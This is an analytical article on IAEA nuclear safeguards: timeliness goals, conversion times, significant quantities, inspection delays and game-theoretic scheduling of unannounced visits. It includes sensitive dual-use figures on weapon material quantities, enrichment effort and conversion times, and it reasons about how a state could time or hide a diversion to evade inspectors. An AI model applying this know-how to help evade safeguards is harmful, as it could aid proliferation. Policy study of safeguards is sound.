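# Detection timeliness, conversion times and breakout estimates in nuclear safeguards

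## Nuclear safeguards and why time matters in them

Nuclear safeguards are the measurements, inspections and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that governments keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Much of this work resembles auditing, in that inspectors compare a plant's records with the material actually there. A court can still order money returned if an auditor finds a fraud a year late, but if inspectors find a year late that bomb material is missing, the state that took it may already have a bomb. Much of the theory and practice of safeguards therefore concerns how long a violation takes, how soon inspectors can detect it, and what other governments can still do once they know.

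### The two bomb materials

Nuclear weapons need either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Mined uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment, now done mostly in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) defines uranium below 20 per cent as low-enriched and uranium at 20 per cent or above as highly enriched. Weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent, which is what "weapon-grade" usually means.

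Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside reactors, when uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays in two steps to plutonium-239. The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste products, and a chemical treatment called reprocessing separates it from them.

Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and the plutonium that a reprocessing plant recovers for fuel can also be used in weapons. The IAEA therefore classifies material by how close it is to being usable in a weapon. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are "direct-use" material. Low-enriched and natural uranium are "indirect-use" because someone would first have to enrich them or irradiate them in a reactor.

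### What a comprehensive agreement covers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. Each state that makes this promise signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. The inspection procedures do not apply to mines or ore mills.

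"All" includes material that the state has not declared, so the IAEA has to look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. In undeclared production, for example, operators could slip extra uranium targets into an inspected reactor, irradiate them to make plutonium, and take them out again.

The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material. It divides its nuclear industry into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes stock. Inspectors check those figures with independent measurements, and use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved anything between visits. Any remaining difference between the accounts and the physical stock is recorded as "material unaccounted for". A difference doesn't necessarily mean that material has been diverted, because every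 measurement in a plant that handles powders and liquids carries some error.

### How much matters, and how it might go missing

Inspectors cannot chase every gram, so they need a threshold. Theirs is the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of one explosive device cannot be excluded. The IAEA currently uses these values:

| Material | One significant quantity |
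|---|---|
| Plutonium (containing less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (bred from thorium in reactors) | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The uranium figures include only the uranium-235. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 25 kg of uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent. For ordinary reactor fuel at 4 per cent, one SQ is nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium. An SQ includes an allowance for what a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing and machining, so it differs from a critical mass, the least amount that sustains a chain reaction.

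Diversion is the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb programme. An abrupt diversion removes about one SQ at once. The IAEA also counts a smaller removal as abrupt if it takes a large fraction of the declared stock. A protracted diversion removes small amounts that add up to an SQ over one accounting period. For example, taking roughly 150 grams of plutonium a week would yield 8 kg in a year.

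An inspector can find a missing container by counting containers between the main stocktakings, but small amounts of powder removed over time may show up only when the whole year's material balance fails to close. A state that diverts material will presumably also try to hide the diversion. It might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. The IAEA notes that concealment can begin before any material has moved.

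### The timing condition

For a warning to be of use in stopping a breach, it has to come early enough for somebody to act on it:

detection lag + response time < time to complete the breach

The detection lag runs from the start of the breach to its discovery. The response time runs from discovery until outside action can stop or reverse the breach. The time to complete the breach also runs from its start, but its end depends on what counts as completion, which might be a stock of weapon-grade material, a set of finished metal components or a usable weapon. Much of the public argument about Iran has concerned breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach the first of these endpoints, with enough weapon-grade material for one bomb.

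As a hypothetical example of the condition, suppose a state abruptly diverts low-enriched uranium and needs nine months to enrich it further and then turn it into metal. Inspectors discover the diversion after one month, and other governments need four more months to agree on pressure strong enough to make the state stop. That takes five months in total, which leaves four to spare, so the condition holds.

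Suppose the state instead takes separated plutonium and needs three weeks to make the components. If inspectors and governments act as quickly as before, the state finishes about a week before the inspectors notice anything.

More frequent inspections would not help in the plutonium case. Daily inspections would cut the detection lag from a month to a day, but governments would still need four months to deal with a breach that takes three weeks. For the response to come in time, the detection lag can be no longer than the time to complete the breach minus the response time. When the response takes longer than the breach, that difference is negative, and no schedule of inspections, not even a permanent live camera, can satisfy the condition. The remaining options are to speed up the response or slow down the breach, for instance by keeping material in forms that take a long time to turn into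 a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long different materials take to become metal weapon components, and calls these estimates conversion times.

Protracted diversion fits the same inequality, though less well. The months spent taking material count towards the time to complete the breach, so inspectors have longer to detect it, although there is less to detect in any one week.

### The 1946 report

The idea is older than the IAEA. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the group's physicist. Their findings came out that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the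 Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants first tried to make inspection work, but gave up. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of their steps, so inspectors would constantly have to judge intentions. The consultants also cited an estimate that a single gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. A pure police force would fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. Most importantly, the consultants thought mutual suspicion would overwhelm any inspectorate as long as rival nations ran such plants themselves. They concluded unanimously that a ban policed by inspection alone offered "no prospect of security".

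They then listed what a workable system would need. Reliable warning was high on the list: "Those danger signals must flash early enough to leave time adequate" for other nations to act, alone or together. This is the timing condition in words, and much of their plan can be read as an attempt to satisfy it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. This would make detection faster and less open to dispute. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to show what the ore was for, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes.

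The consultants also wanted to lengthen the time between a breach and a bomb. Barnard and colleagues proposed to "denature" fissile material, mixing it with something that spoils it for bombs and is hard to remove, before leasing it to nations for their power reactors. They estimated that a country that diverted the contents of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. The principle survives for uranium in the 20 per cent enrichment threshold, but largely not for plutonium. The IAEA today treats all plutonium as direct-use material unless at least 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238, so a less convenient mixture of isotopes below that level no longer adds to the official estimate of how long a state would need to make a bomb.

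A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its soil. In its closing section, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a seizure "a clear signal of warlike intent" and said other nations would be able to take counter-measures. It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those within reach. The seizure was supposed to warn other nations before any bombs had been made.

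The response they had in mind was rather grim, however. They wrote that the warning would give the United States time to take over the plants on its own territory and "to prepare for atomic warfare". The United States would then be racing to catch up with the violator rather than stopping him, and this would have been little comfort to a country with no plant to take over.

### Paragraph 28

The United States put a version of the plan to the United Nations later in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The system that developed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty left enrichment and reprocessing in national hands and relied on inspection, which is close to the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had thought hopeless. But it kept the group's concern with early warning. Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's 1972 template defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant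 quantities of nuclear ..." and "deterrence of such ...".

The template's definitions include neither "timely" nor "significant". Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, write that the wording was not accurate enough for technical use. They say the IAEA turned the paragraph into a working test of whether an inspector could detect, in good time, the diversion of one significant quantity (SQ) from a given facility. It then used that test to derive inspection routines for each type of plant. The routines cover both kinds of diversion. One part of the inspection goal is to detect whether an SQ has gone missing over a whole accounting period, and the other is to detect whether an SQ has gone missing abruptly at some point during the year.

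Paragraph 28 requires the IAEA to give timely warning but does not specify what the warning must be in time for. It does not mention response, and leaves governments to use whatever time they get. The IAEA therefore controls at most one of the two terms on the left side of the inequality.

### Detection without prevention

Inspectors also cannot stop a diversion they witness. A seal can show that someone has opened a container, but it cannot keep them out. Guards, fences and vaults belong to physical protection, which is the state's own responsibility, and they are no obstacle when the state is the one taking the material. If the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, its Board of Governors may report the matter to the UN Security Council, but under the IAEA's template it must also give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. This is fair to a state that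 has merely kept poor records, but it takes time.

Safeguards can therefore prevent a bomb only by influencing what people decide to do. Other governments may act on a warning, or the state may hold back because it expects to be caught. The IAEA says that deterrence cannot really be quantified, but expects it to grow with the ability to detect. That seems right, but timing also seems to matter. A government that expects to finish its bomb before others respond can reasonably hope for a milder punishment than was threatened, because a finished bomb gives others a reason to be cautious. Some governments might still be deterred by the fear of sanctions that arrive later.

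## Conversion times and the IAEA's deadlines for detection

How soon a government could finish a bomb depends largely on which material it takes. Plutonium metal needs only casting and machining, while the plutonium in spent fuel is useless for weapons until somebody has reprocessed the fuel. The IAEA puts figures on the difference in its conversion times, which run until the state has finished metal components. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary gives the same values as the 2001 edition:

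| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials, unirradiated, as oxides or other compounds, in mixed fuel or in scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months |

The IAEA gives these conversion times as orders of magnitude ("order of days", "order of weeks"). In the second row, pure compounds tend to take closer to one week, and mixtures and scrap closer to three.

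A conversion time is closer to a minimum than to a forecast. It assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested its processes (perhaps by making dummy components from a substitute material), and assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The IAEA also leaves out the time needed to move the diverted material to the workshop, assemble the device, and do anything after that, which estimates of weaponisation time cover instead.

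The shortest conversion time is a believable minimum, though. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) checked it against the Hiroshima bomb. Cochran estimated that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kg of highly enriched uranium by 14 July 1945, only 3 kg more than went into the weapon. Shipping the metal to Los Alamos took about two days, and the last finished components left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Allowing for some losses, Cochran concluded that Los Alamos had made the last components in nine days or less. He inferred this from production and shipping dates, and wartime Los Alamos was not a typical workshop. But its staff were doing the job for the first time, and their bomb needed more than one significant quantity (SQ). An implosion weapon made from a single SQ would need only one or two components.

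### The timeliness goals

The timeliness goals are the IAEA's own deadlines for noticing an abrupt diversion, and they determine how often inspectors visit. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA set them at one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for irradiated direct-use material and one year for indirect-use material. Setting them beside the conversion times gives an awkward comparison:

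| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Goal compared with conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month | Three to four times as long |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month | Longer than the whole range |
| Irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | Equal to the slowest case, three times the fastest |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year | Equal to the slowest case, four times the fastest |

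In every row, a state working at the fast end of the range could finish its components before the deadline. With metal or unirradiated compounds, even a state working at the slow end could.

The state also chooses when to start. If inspectors come on the first of each month and the state removes plutonium metal on the second, it could have finished components by about the 12th. The inspectors would discover that the metal was missing on the first of the next month, nearly three weeks after the components were finished.

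The IAEA's rule in 2001 was that detection times should "correspond approximately" to conversion times. A detection time of one month roughly corresponds to a conversion time of three weeks but not to one of seven days, a gap that Cochran called puzzling.

### Where the numbers came from

The goals date from the 1970s. The IAEA's 1972 template did not define "timely" or "significant", and the agency passed the problem to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts. SAGSI worked on it for several years. According to Cochran, it decided that four quantities needed values: the amount of material, the time to detection, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm.

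It delivered its estimates in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms. Larrimore, who joined the agency's safeguards department in 1985, writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the agency kept the timeliness goals for 40 years with one change.

A one-month deadline is hard to derive from a conversion time of seven to ten days. It is probably a compromise with what inspectors could manage and states would tolerate. Under the 1972 template, the IAEA must avoid hampering a country's economic development or interfering unduly in how its plants are run.

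By rough arithmetic, a stricter goal would have required many more inspections. In 2000 the IAEA evaluated 58 facilities that held unirradiated direct-use material, according to *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a briefing from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Visiting all of them monthly would take about 700 inspections a year, and visiting them weekly would take about 3,000. Cochran reports that the IAEA carried out 2,363 inspections in 2003 across all types of facilities worldwide. Remote cameras could now replace some visits, but SAGSI could not have counted on them in 1977.

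The IAEA didn't always keep even to the monthly schedule. Cochran blames limited resources and resistance from member countries. FDD reports that in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals for direct-use material at 85 per cent of the facilities concerned, and partly met them at another 7 per cent. For the goals to count as partly met, inspectors had to carry out the required checks in more than 70 per cent of the intervals during which the facility held at least one SQ. They could also exceed the permitted time between full stocktakings, and the time for resolving anomalies, by no more than 30 per cent.

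These scores record whether inspectors did the scheduled work on time, and they do not cover undeclared material. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, looked at the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and found that the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in all four, although it detected the violation only in North Korea.

### Longer intervals under integrated safeguards

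Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote detailed inspection rules, the Safeguards Criteria, for each type of facility. The rules assumed that any state might have the means to convert diverted material, whatever else the agency knew about that state. Inspectors therefore applied the same schedule to similar plants regardless of how much concern a country raised. The US Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that much of the safeguards budget went on Japan, Germany and Canada, which few people regarded as likely to build a bomb.

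States with large nuclear industries complained about this. Safeguards professionals also disagreed about what the deadlines were for. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) described widely differing opinions on how to define timeliness, how much of it the agency needed, and whether effort would be better spent on detecting smaller losses. Jennekens ran the safeguards department at the time. He and Lovett noted that many member states had begun to care more about assurance that nobody was diverting material than about deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. An annual finding may be enough for a government that mainly wants reassurance about its neighbours.

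The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 led to changes in safeguards that also allowed the IAEA to relax some of its deadlines. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a safeguards agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has a protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants or undeclared nuclear activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. It can then apply "integrated safeguards", which combine measures under both agreements and involve less inspection at some facilities.

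Larrimore describes only one change to the timeliness goals. With this system, the IAEA extended the goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year, because it assumed it would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, reports that this reduced inspections at ordinary light-water reactors from four a year to one.

The conversion time for spent fuel, one to three months, assumes that a reprocessing plant is ready to operate. A state without one would have to build it first. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study which concluded that a crude plant could start work four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. He also cites a Sandia study that estimated a preparation time of about eight months with a staff of six technicians.

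These months of construction do not by themselves justify an annual inspection, because the state can build the plant before it touches any fuel. It could build in secret, wait for the yearly inspection to end, and then remove the fuel. On the Oak Ridge figures, it could have plutonium metal within weeks, and inspectors might not count the fuel again for most of a year. How safe the longer interval is therefore depends on the IAEA's ability to find a hidden plant. The broader conclusion reports only that the IAEA has found no indications of such a plant, which does not prove that none exists.

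### State-level approaches and the new "detection time"

The IAEA has since moved away from standard schedules for each type of plant. Under the State-level concept, a term it first used in its report for 2004, it designs an inspection plan for each country. Analysts work out the technically plausible routes that state could take to obtain one SQ of weapon-usable metal. One route might be to divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site.

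The analysts set objectives for detecting activity along each route, with performance targets for those objectives. A target might require a certain probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period. The IAEA can adjust the probability and the period to the state and the route, whereas under the Safeguards Criteria it had a schedule for each material.

This seems a sensible way to spend limited inspection days, because a country with one research reactor and almost no chemical industry poses a different problem from a country with a reprocessing plant. The approach also makes the deadlines harder for outsiders to check, because the state-level plans are internal documents. FDD reports that integrated safeguards still involve minimum timeliness goals, but that by 2010 the IAEA's yearly implementation report no longer scored timeliness separately. By 2015 the report contained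 no figures on goal attainment.

Larrimore also points out that the IAEA listed timely detection of undeclared activities as its first objective under the State-level concept, but nobody had settled what "timely" should mean. For declared plutonium, the IAEA can schedule inspections according to the conversion time. A hidden plant has no inspection schedule, so the agency would need another basis for deciding how often to review satellite images or take environmental samples. Larrimore proposed aiming for early warning that a weapon capability was developing, and asked whether governments would support formal deadlines for it.

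The change of method also altered the meaning of "detection time" in the IAEA's glossary. In 2001 the agency defined it as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, a limit that inspectors could meet or miss. In 2022 it defined the term as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a route to a weapon, for example the time from diversion until the end of the route. This time depends on what the state has to do, and inspectors plan their visits around it. Neither definition describes how long detection actually takes.

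The newer version fits the analysis of routes better, but it allows no time for a response. If the time available runs until the state has its metal components, an inspector who discovers the diversion on the last day still meets the deadline. Other governments could then interrupt only the assembly of the bomb. The 2001 definition had the same weakness, since it tied detection to the conversion time without deducting time for a response.

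### Whether a significant quantity is too large

All these deadlines apply to the loss of one SQ, so they also depend on whether the IAEA has chosen the right amount. Cochran argued that it had not. He cited earlier work by his organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which called for cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. The NRDC estimated what a pure fission bomb would need at different levels of skill:

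| Explosive yield | Plutonium, low to high skill | Highly enriched uranium, low to high skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg to 1 kg | 8 kg to 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg to 3 kg | 16 kg to 5 kg |

The factor of eight comes from the most demanding case in this table, a one-kiloton bomb built by highly skilled designers. A country making its first weapon is unlikely to have designers that skilled, and may well want a larger explosion. For a 20-kiloton bomb built with low skill, the NRDC estimates 6 kg of plutonium, which is not far below the IAEA's 8 kg.

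A smaller reduction has better support. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes the US Department of Energy as stating in 1994 that, hypothetically, 4 kg of plutonium is sufficient for one nuclear explosive device. In the IAEA's defense, the SQ allows for processing losses, so a bomb containing 4 kg could require more plutonium at the start. But the Office of Technology Assessment adds that the bomb-maker can recover much of what is lost. Halving the plutonium value looks defensible for a capable state. The Department of Energy had made no equivalent statement about uranium-235.

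For plutonium metal, a smaller SQ would hardly change the conversion time, because casting a 4 kg component takes about as long as casting an 8 kg one. But it would affect which places inspectors visit, because timeliness checks apply when a facility holds at least one SQ. A store with 5 kg of plutonium is currently below that threshold and would come under the monthly schedule if the SQ were 4 kg.

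A plant of a given capacity needs half as long to enrich half as much low-enriched uranium, so the size of the SQ directly affects how long enrichment takes. Cochran points out that one SQ of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, about 375 kg, yields 79 to 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium after further enrichment, enough for three bombs by the IAEA's own count. At that level of enrichment, the 75 kg threshold looks too high even if one rejects the NRDC's estimates.

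### Can any schedule cover metal and oxide?

Cochran's more serious criticism concerned separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. He accepted the IAEA's estimate of seven to ten days for metal and thought the lower end of the range for compounds, about a week, was also right. He recommended setting the detection goals at the lower end of the conversion times, but did not think this would solve the problem, because even immediate detection would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure, or indeed for IAEA staff to write a report and the Board of Governors to send it to the UN Security Council. He concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold an SQ of either metal or compounds, or to run reprocessing or enrichment plants.

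The conversion times describe a worst case, in which the state has already prepared everything, but for metal and oxide that case is plausible. The preparations are mainly a small metal workshop and the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, and a government that plans to seize plutonium has good reason to have both ready beforehand. Ordinary safeguards inspections do not look for the non-nuclear parts, because they contain no nuclear material.

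A better reply is that deterrence does not require certain or even probable detection. The IAEA aims for a 90 per cent probability of detecting a diversion. The Office of Technology Assessment argues that far less could be enough to deter, since a system with only a 10 per cent chance of detection still prevents a state from being more than 90 per cent confident of escaping notice. Unannounced visits could produce a risk of this size quite cheaply. Suppose that inspectors arrive at random, once a month on average, and always notice missing material. The chance that at least one visit falls within *t* days of the diversion is:

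1 − e^(−*t*/30)

For metal, this gives a 21 per cent risk of detection if the state needs seven days and 28 per cent if it needs ten. For a mixture that takes three weeks to convert, the risk is 50 per cent. A careful state could avoid any risk by converting the material between fixed monthly visits, so making visits unpredictable helps considerably here.

This reply answers only part of Cochran's objection. A state caught on the fourth day still has plutonium metal and perhaps only three to six days of work left, while other governments have barely begun to consult each other. For these materials, inspection can deter and attribute blame, but Cochran is right that it can't reliably provide warning in time.

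His proposed ban has drawbacks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes under safeguards, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought many states would not have accepted safeguards without access to peaceful nuclear technology. A ban would also apply to countries with no interest in weapons. But supporters of the present arrangement have to accept that they are relying mostly on a government's intentions when its country has a stock of separated plutonium. The policy paper *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient* describes countries with such fuel plants as "within arm's reach of nuclear weapons", which seems fair.

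### Spent fuel and low-enriched uranium

The IAEA's case is considerably stronger for spent fuel. In a country with no reprocessing plant, the worst case is hard to achieve because the state would have to build a shielded chemical plant and keep it hidden. Confidence that no such plant exists is a good reason for longer intervals between inspections, as long as the agency keeps looking for one.

The conversion time of one to three months for irradiated fuel is misleading where a country already reprocesses fuel openly. Cochran argued that a state with a reprocessing plant of pilot size or larger could hide the diversion of separated plutonium within the plant's accounting errors. In that case the relevant conversion time is one to three weeks.

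Low-enriched uranium is harder to judge. Cochran calculated that making 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93.5 per cent takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU, the measure of enrichment effort) from natural uranium, but only about 900 from reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent if the state leaves a lot of uranium-235 in the waste. He quotes Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would occupy about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Such a plant could do 900 SWU in about nine weeks, and the state would then need at most a few more weeks to make the metal components, so the whole process would take well under the one year allowed by a one-year timeliness goal.

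Confidence that no hidden plant exists is less reliable here than for spent fuel, because a small centrifuge hall is much easier to conceal than a reprocessing plant. Inspectors are better able to detect illicit production at declared enrichment plants. Miller says that environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and a laboratory analyses the particles, has dramatically improved the detection of illicit highly enriched uranium production since 1995.

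More frequent checks could also be more useful for low-enriched uranium than for metal. If inspectors discovered a diversion of reactor fuel within two weeks, the state in this example would still need about seven weeks to finish enriching it, plus time to make the components. A slower enrichment plant would give other governments even more time to respond.

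## How long inspections take to find a diversion

Two weeks would be a very short detection lag by the IAEA's usual standards. Inspectors first have to visit the plant and may then need laboratory results. After that, they have to rule out innocent explanations and report to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

### From the plant to the Board

The wait for an inspection depends on the facility. In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, a little over two per site. If these were spread evenly, each site would get a visit about every five months, but the agency goes more often to places with sensitive material. At a plant with monthly inspections, the wait is a month at most.

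Laboratory work can take much longer. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the median time from collecting a uranium sample to the final evaluation was 113 days. For environmental samples it was 139 days, even after a 40 per cent reduction over eight years. Inspectors can measure some uranium on the spot with portable equipment, but in 2019 they did so for only 59 of the 442 uranium samples they took for accounting.

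If a result looks wrong, the IAEA asks the state to explain it, and this stage has no fixed length. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a small example from Iran. In 2011, inspectors at an Iranian laboratory found a 19.8 kg difference between the amount of nuclear material Iran had declared and the amount they measured. More than a year later, Iran and the IAEA had still not fully resolved it. The material was natural uranium and waste, and far short of a significant quantity (SQ), so nobody could have made a bomb from it. But a state that wanted to delay a more serious finding could offer its explanations one at a time.

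The Board normally meets five times a year. The Director General can send it a report between meetings, so this step need not add much delay if the evidence is clear.

Suppose a state removes low-enriched uranium the day after a monthly visit and hides the loss so well that only laboratory analysis can detect it. At the 2019 median, the evaluation would arrive about 143 days after the diversion, and nobody would yet have asked the state for an explanation. By then, a state that needed three months to convert the uranium would have finished, while one that needed twelve months would be less than halfway through.

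### Seals, cameras and monitors

Interim inspections, held between annual stocktakings, shorten the time it takes to find a diversion. They work best where the material is in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, because inspectors can confirm that one is missing without laboratory analysis.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. If a seal on a container is intact, the contents should be the same as last time. Inspectors call this unbroken record of where material and equipment are "continuity of knowledge". When something looks wrong, they may be able to tell from the footage within hours whether a crane moved a cask. But a camera that only stores its pictures doesn't shorten the time it takes to find a diversion, because inspectors don't see the pictures until the next visit.

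Remote transmission lets the IAEA receive data from cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors without waiting for an inspector to visit. At the end of 2019 the IAEA had 1,425 cameras at 261 facilities and received data remotely from 140 facilities. Someone still has to review and interpret the data.

An online enrichment monitor, which replaces one laboratory test, sits on a pipe in an enrichment plant and counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off. Combined with the gas's pressure and temperature, the count gives the enrichment level continuously. This is valuable because a centrifuge plant takes only hours to reach full production after operators rearrange it, as Marvin Miller explains in a passage Cochran quotes.

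The monitor might not catch a state that made extra uranium at the normal enrichment level. Miller described how an operator could understate a plant's capacity, wait for inspectors to leave after their monthly visit, and feed in undeclared uranium. To detect this, inspectors need to know how much gas goes through the plant as well as how enriched it is. Short-notice random inspections help because the operator cannot count on several weeks without a visit and has less time to hide the extra cylinders. They do not speed up laboratory analysis or the debate over what the results mean.

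### Choosing the date of a visit

Game theorists have studied how much an inspector gains by being unpredictable. In the simplest case, a full stocktaking at the end of each year always reveals a diversion, and inspectors can make one extra visit during the year. If the state knows the visit will be on 1 July, it can start diverting material on 1 January, just after the last stocktaking, or on 2 July, and go undetected for six months either way.

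H. Diamond worked out the best random date in 1982. Let the year run from 0 to 1, and consider a state that could start at time *t* but is thinking of waiting one more day. Waiting normally costs it a day of undetected time, because the inspection that catches it will still come on the same date. But the visit might happen to fall on that day. The state could then start just after it and be safe until the end of the year, a gain of 1 − *t*. The inspector wants these two effects to cancel, so that no starting date is better than another. If *f*(*t*) is the probability density of a visit at time *t*, this requires:

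*f*(*t*) × (1 − *t*) = 1, so *f*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*)

The probabilities must add up to one. The area under 1/(1 − *t*) from 0 to a date *b* is −ln(1 − *b*), which equals one when *b* = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The visit therefore falls between 1 January and about 19 August, and later dates in that range are more likely than earlier ones.

Now suppose the state starts at time *s*, before 19 August. Without the extra visit, it would go undetected until the end of the year, for a time of 1 − *s*. A visit at a later time *t* shortens this by 1 − *t*. Multiplying that saving by the density 1/(1 − *t*) gives exactly 1 at every date from *s* to *b*, so the average saving is simply *b* − *s*. The expected detection lag is then:

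(1 − *s*) − (*b* − *s*) = 1 − *b* = 1/e

This is about 0.368 of a year, or 4.4 months, and doesn't depend on *s*. A state that starts diverting material after 19 August will avoid the visit, but the final stocktaking is then less than 4.4 months away.

The inspector cannot do better than this, because the state can randomise too. The state starts the diversion on 1 January with probability 1/e, and otherwise picks a later date so that the probability of having started by time *t* is 1/(e(1 − *t*)), up to the same date in August. The expected lag is then at least 4.4 months whatever date the inspector picks. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, obtain both strategies as a special case of a model in which inspections can give wrong results.

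To apply her strategy, the inspector draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and goes at time 1 − e^(−*u*). If *u* is 0.5, for instance, she goes on 24 May. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) calculates that with two extra visits the expected lag falls to about 2.6 months, compared with four months for two visits on known, evenly spaced dates.

### What the game assumes

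In the model, the state always diverts material once during the year. Both sides fix their dates in advance, and the state knows how many visits there will be. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) set out these conditions in full in *Inspection Games over Time*. They also include two other important conditions, that a visit always detects an earlier diversion and that each extra day without detection is worth the same to the state.

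Perfect detection is a strong assumption even for sealed containers. In Avenhaus and Krieger's example of a storage site, an inspector has two hours to check seals and needs five minutes for each, so she can check 24. If a diversion leaves one broken seal out of 100, she has a 24 per cent chance of finding it. In their formula, the expected lag in years is e^(−*p*), where *p* is the chance that a visit detects the diversion. For *p* = 0.24 the lag is 9.4 months, so imperfect detection removes most of the visit's benefit.

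More thorough visits can therefore be a better use of time than more frequent ones. In a version where inspectors can come only at the end of a quarter, Avenhaus and Krieger find that the expected lag is about six months with one visit that checks 84 seals, two that check 50 each, or three that check 46 each. The single visit takes the fewest hours of checking.

False alarms also help the violator, though less. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the state learns from a false alarm that the year's only visit has taken place, so it can start diverting at once. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real diversion, their formula gives an expected lag of 4.7 months, compared with 4.4 months without either error.

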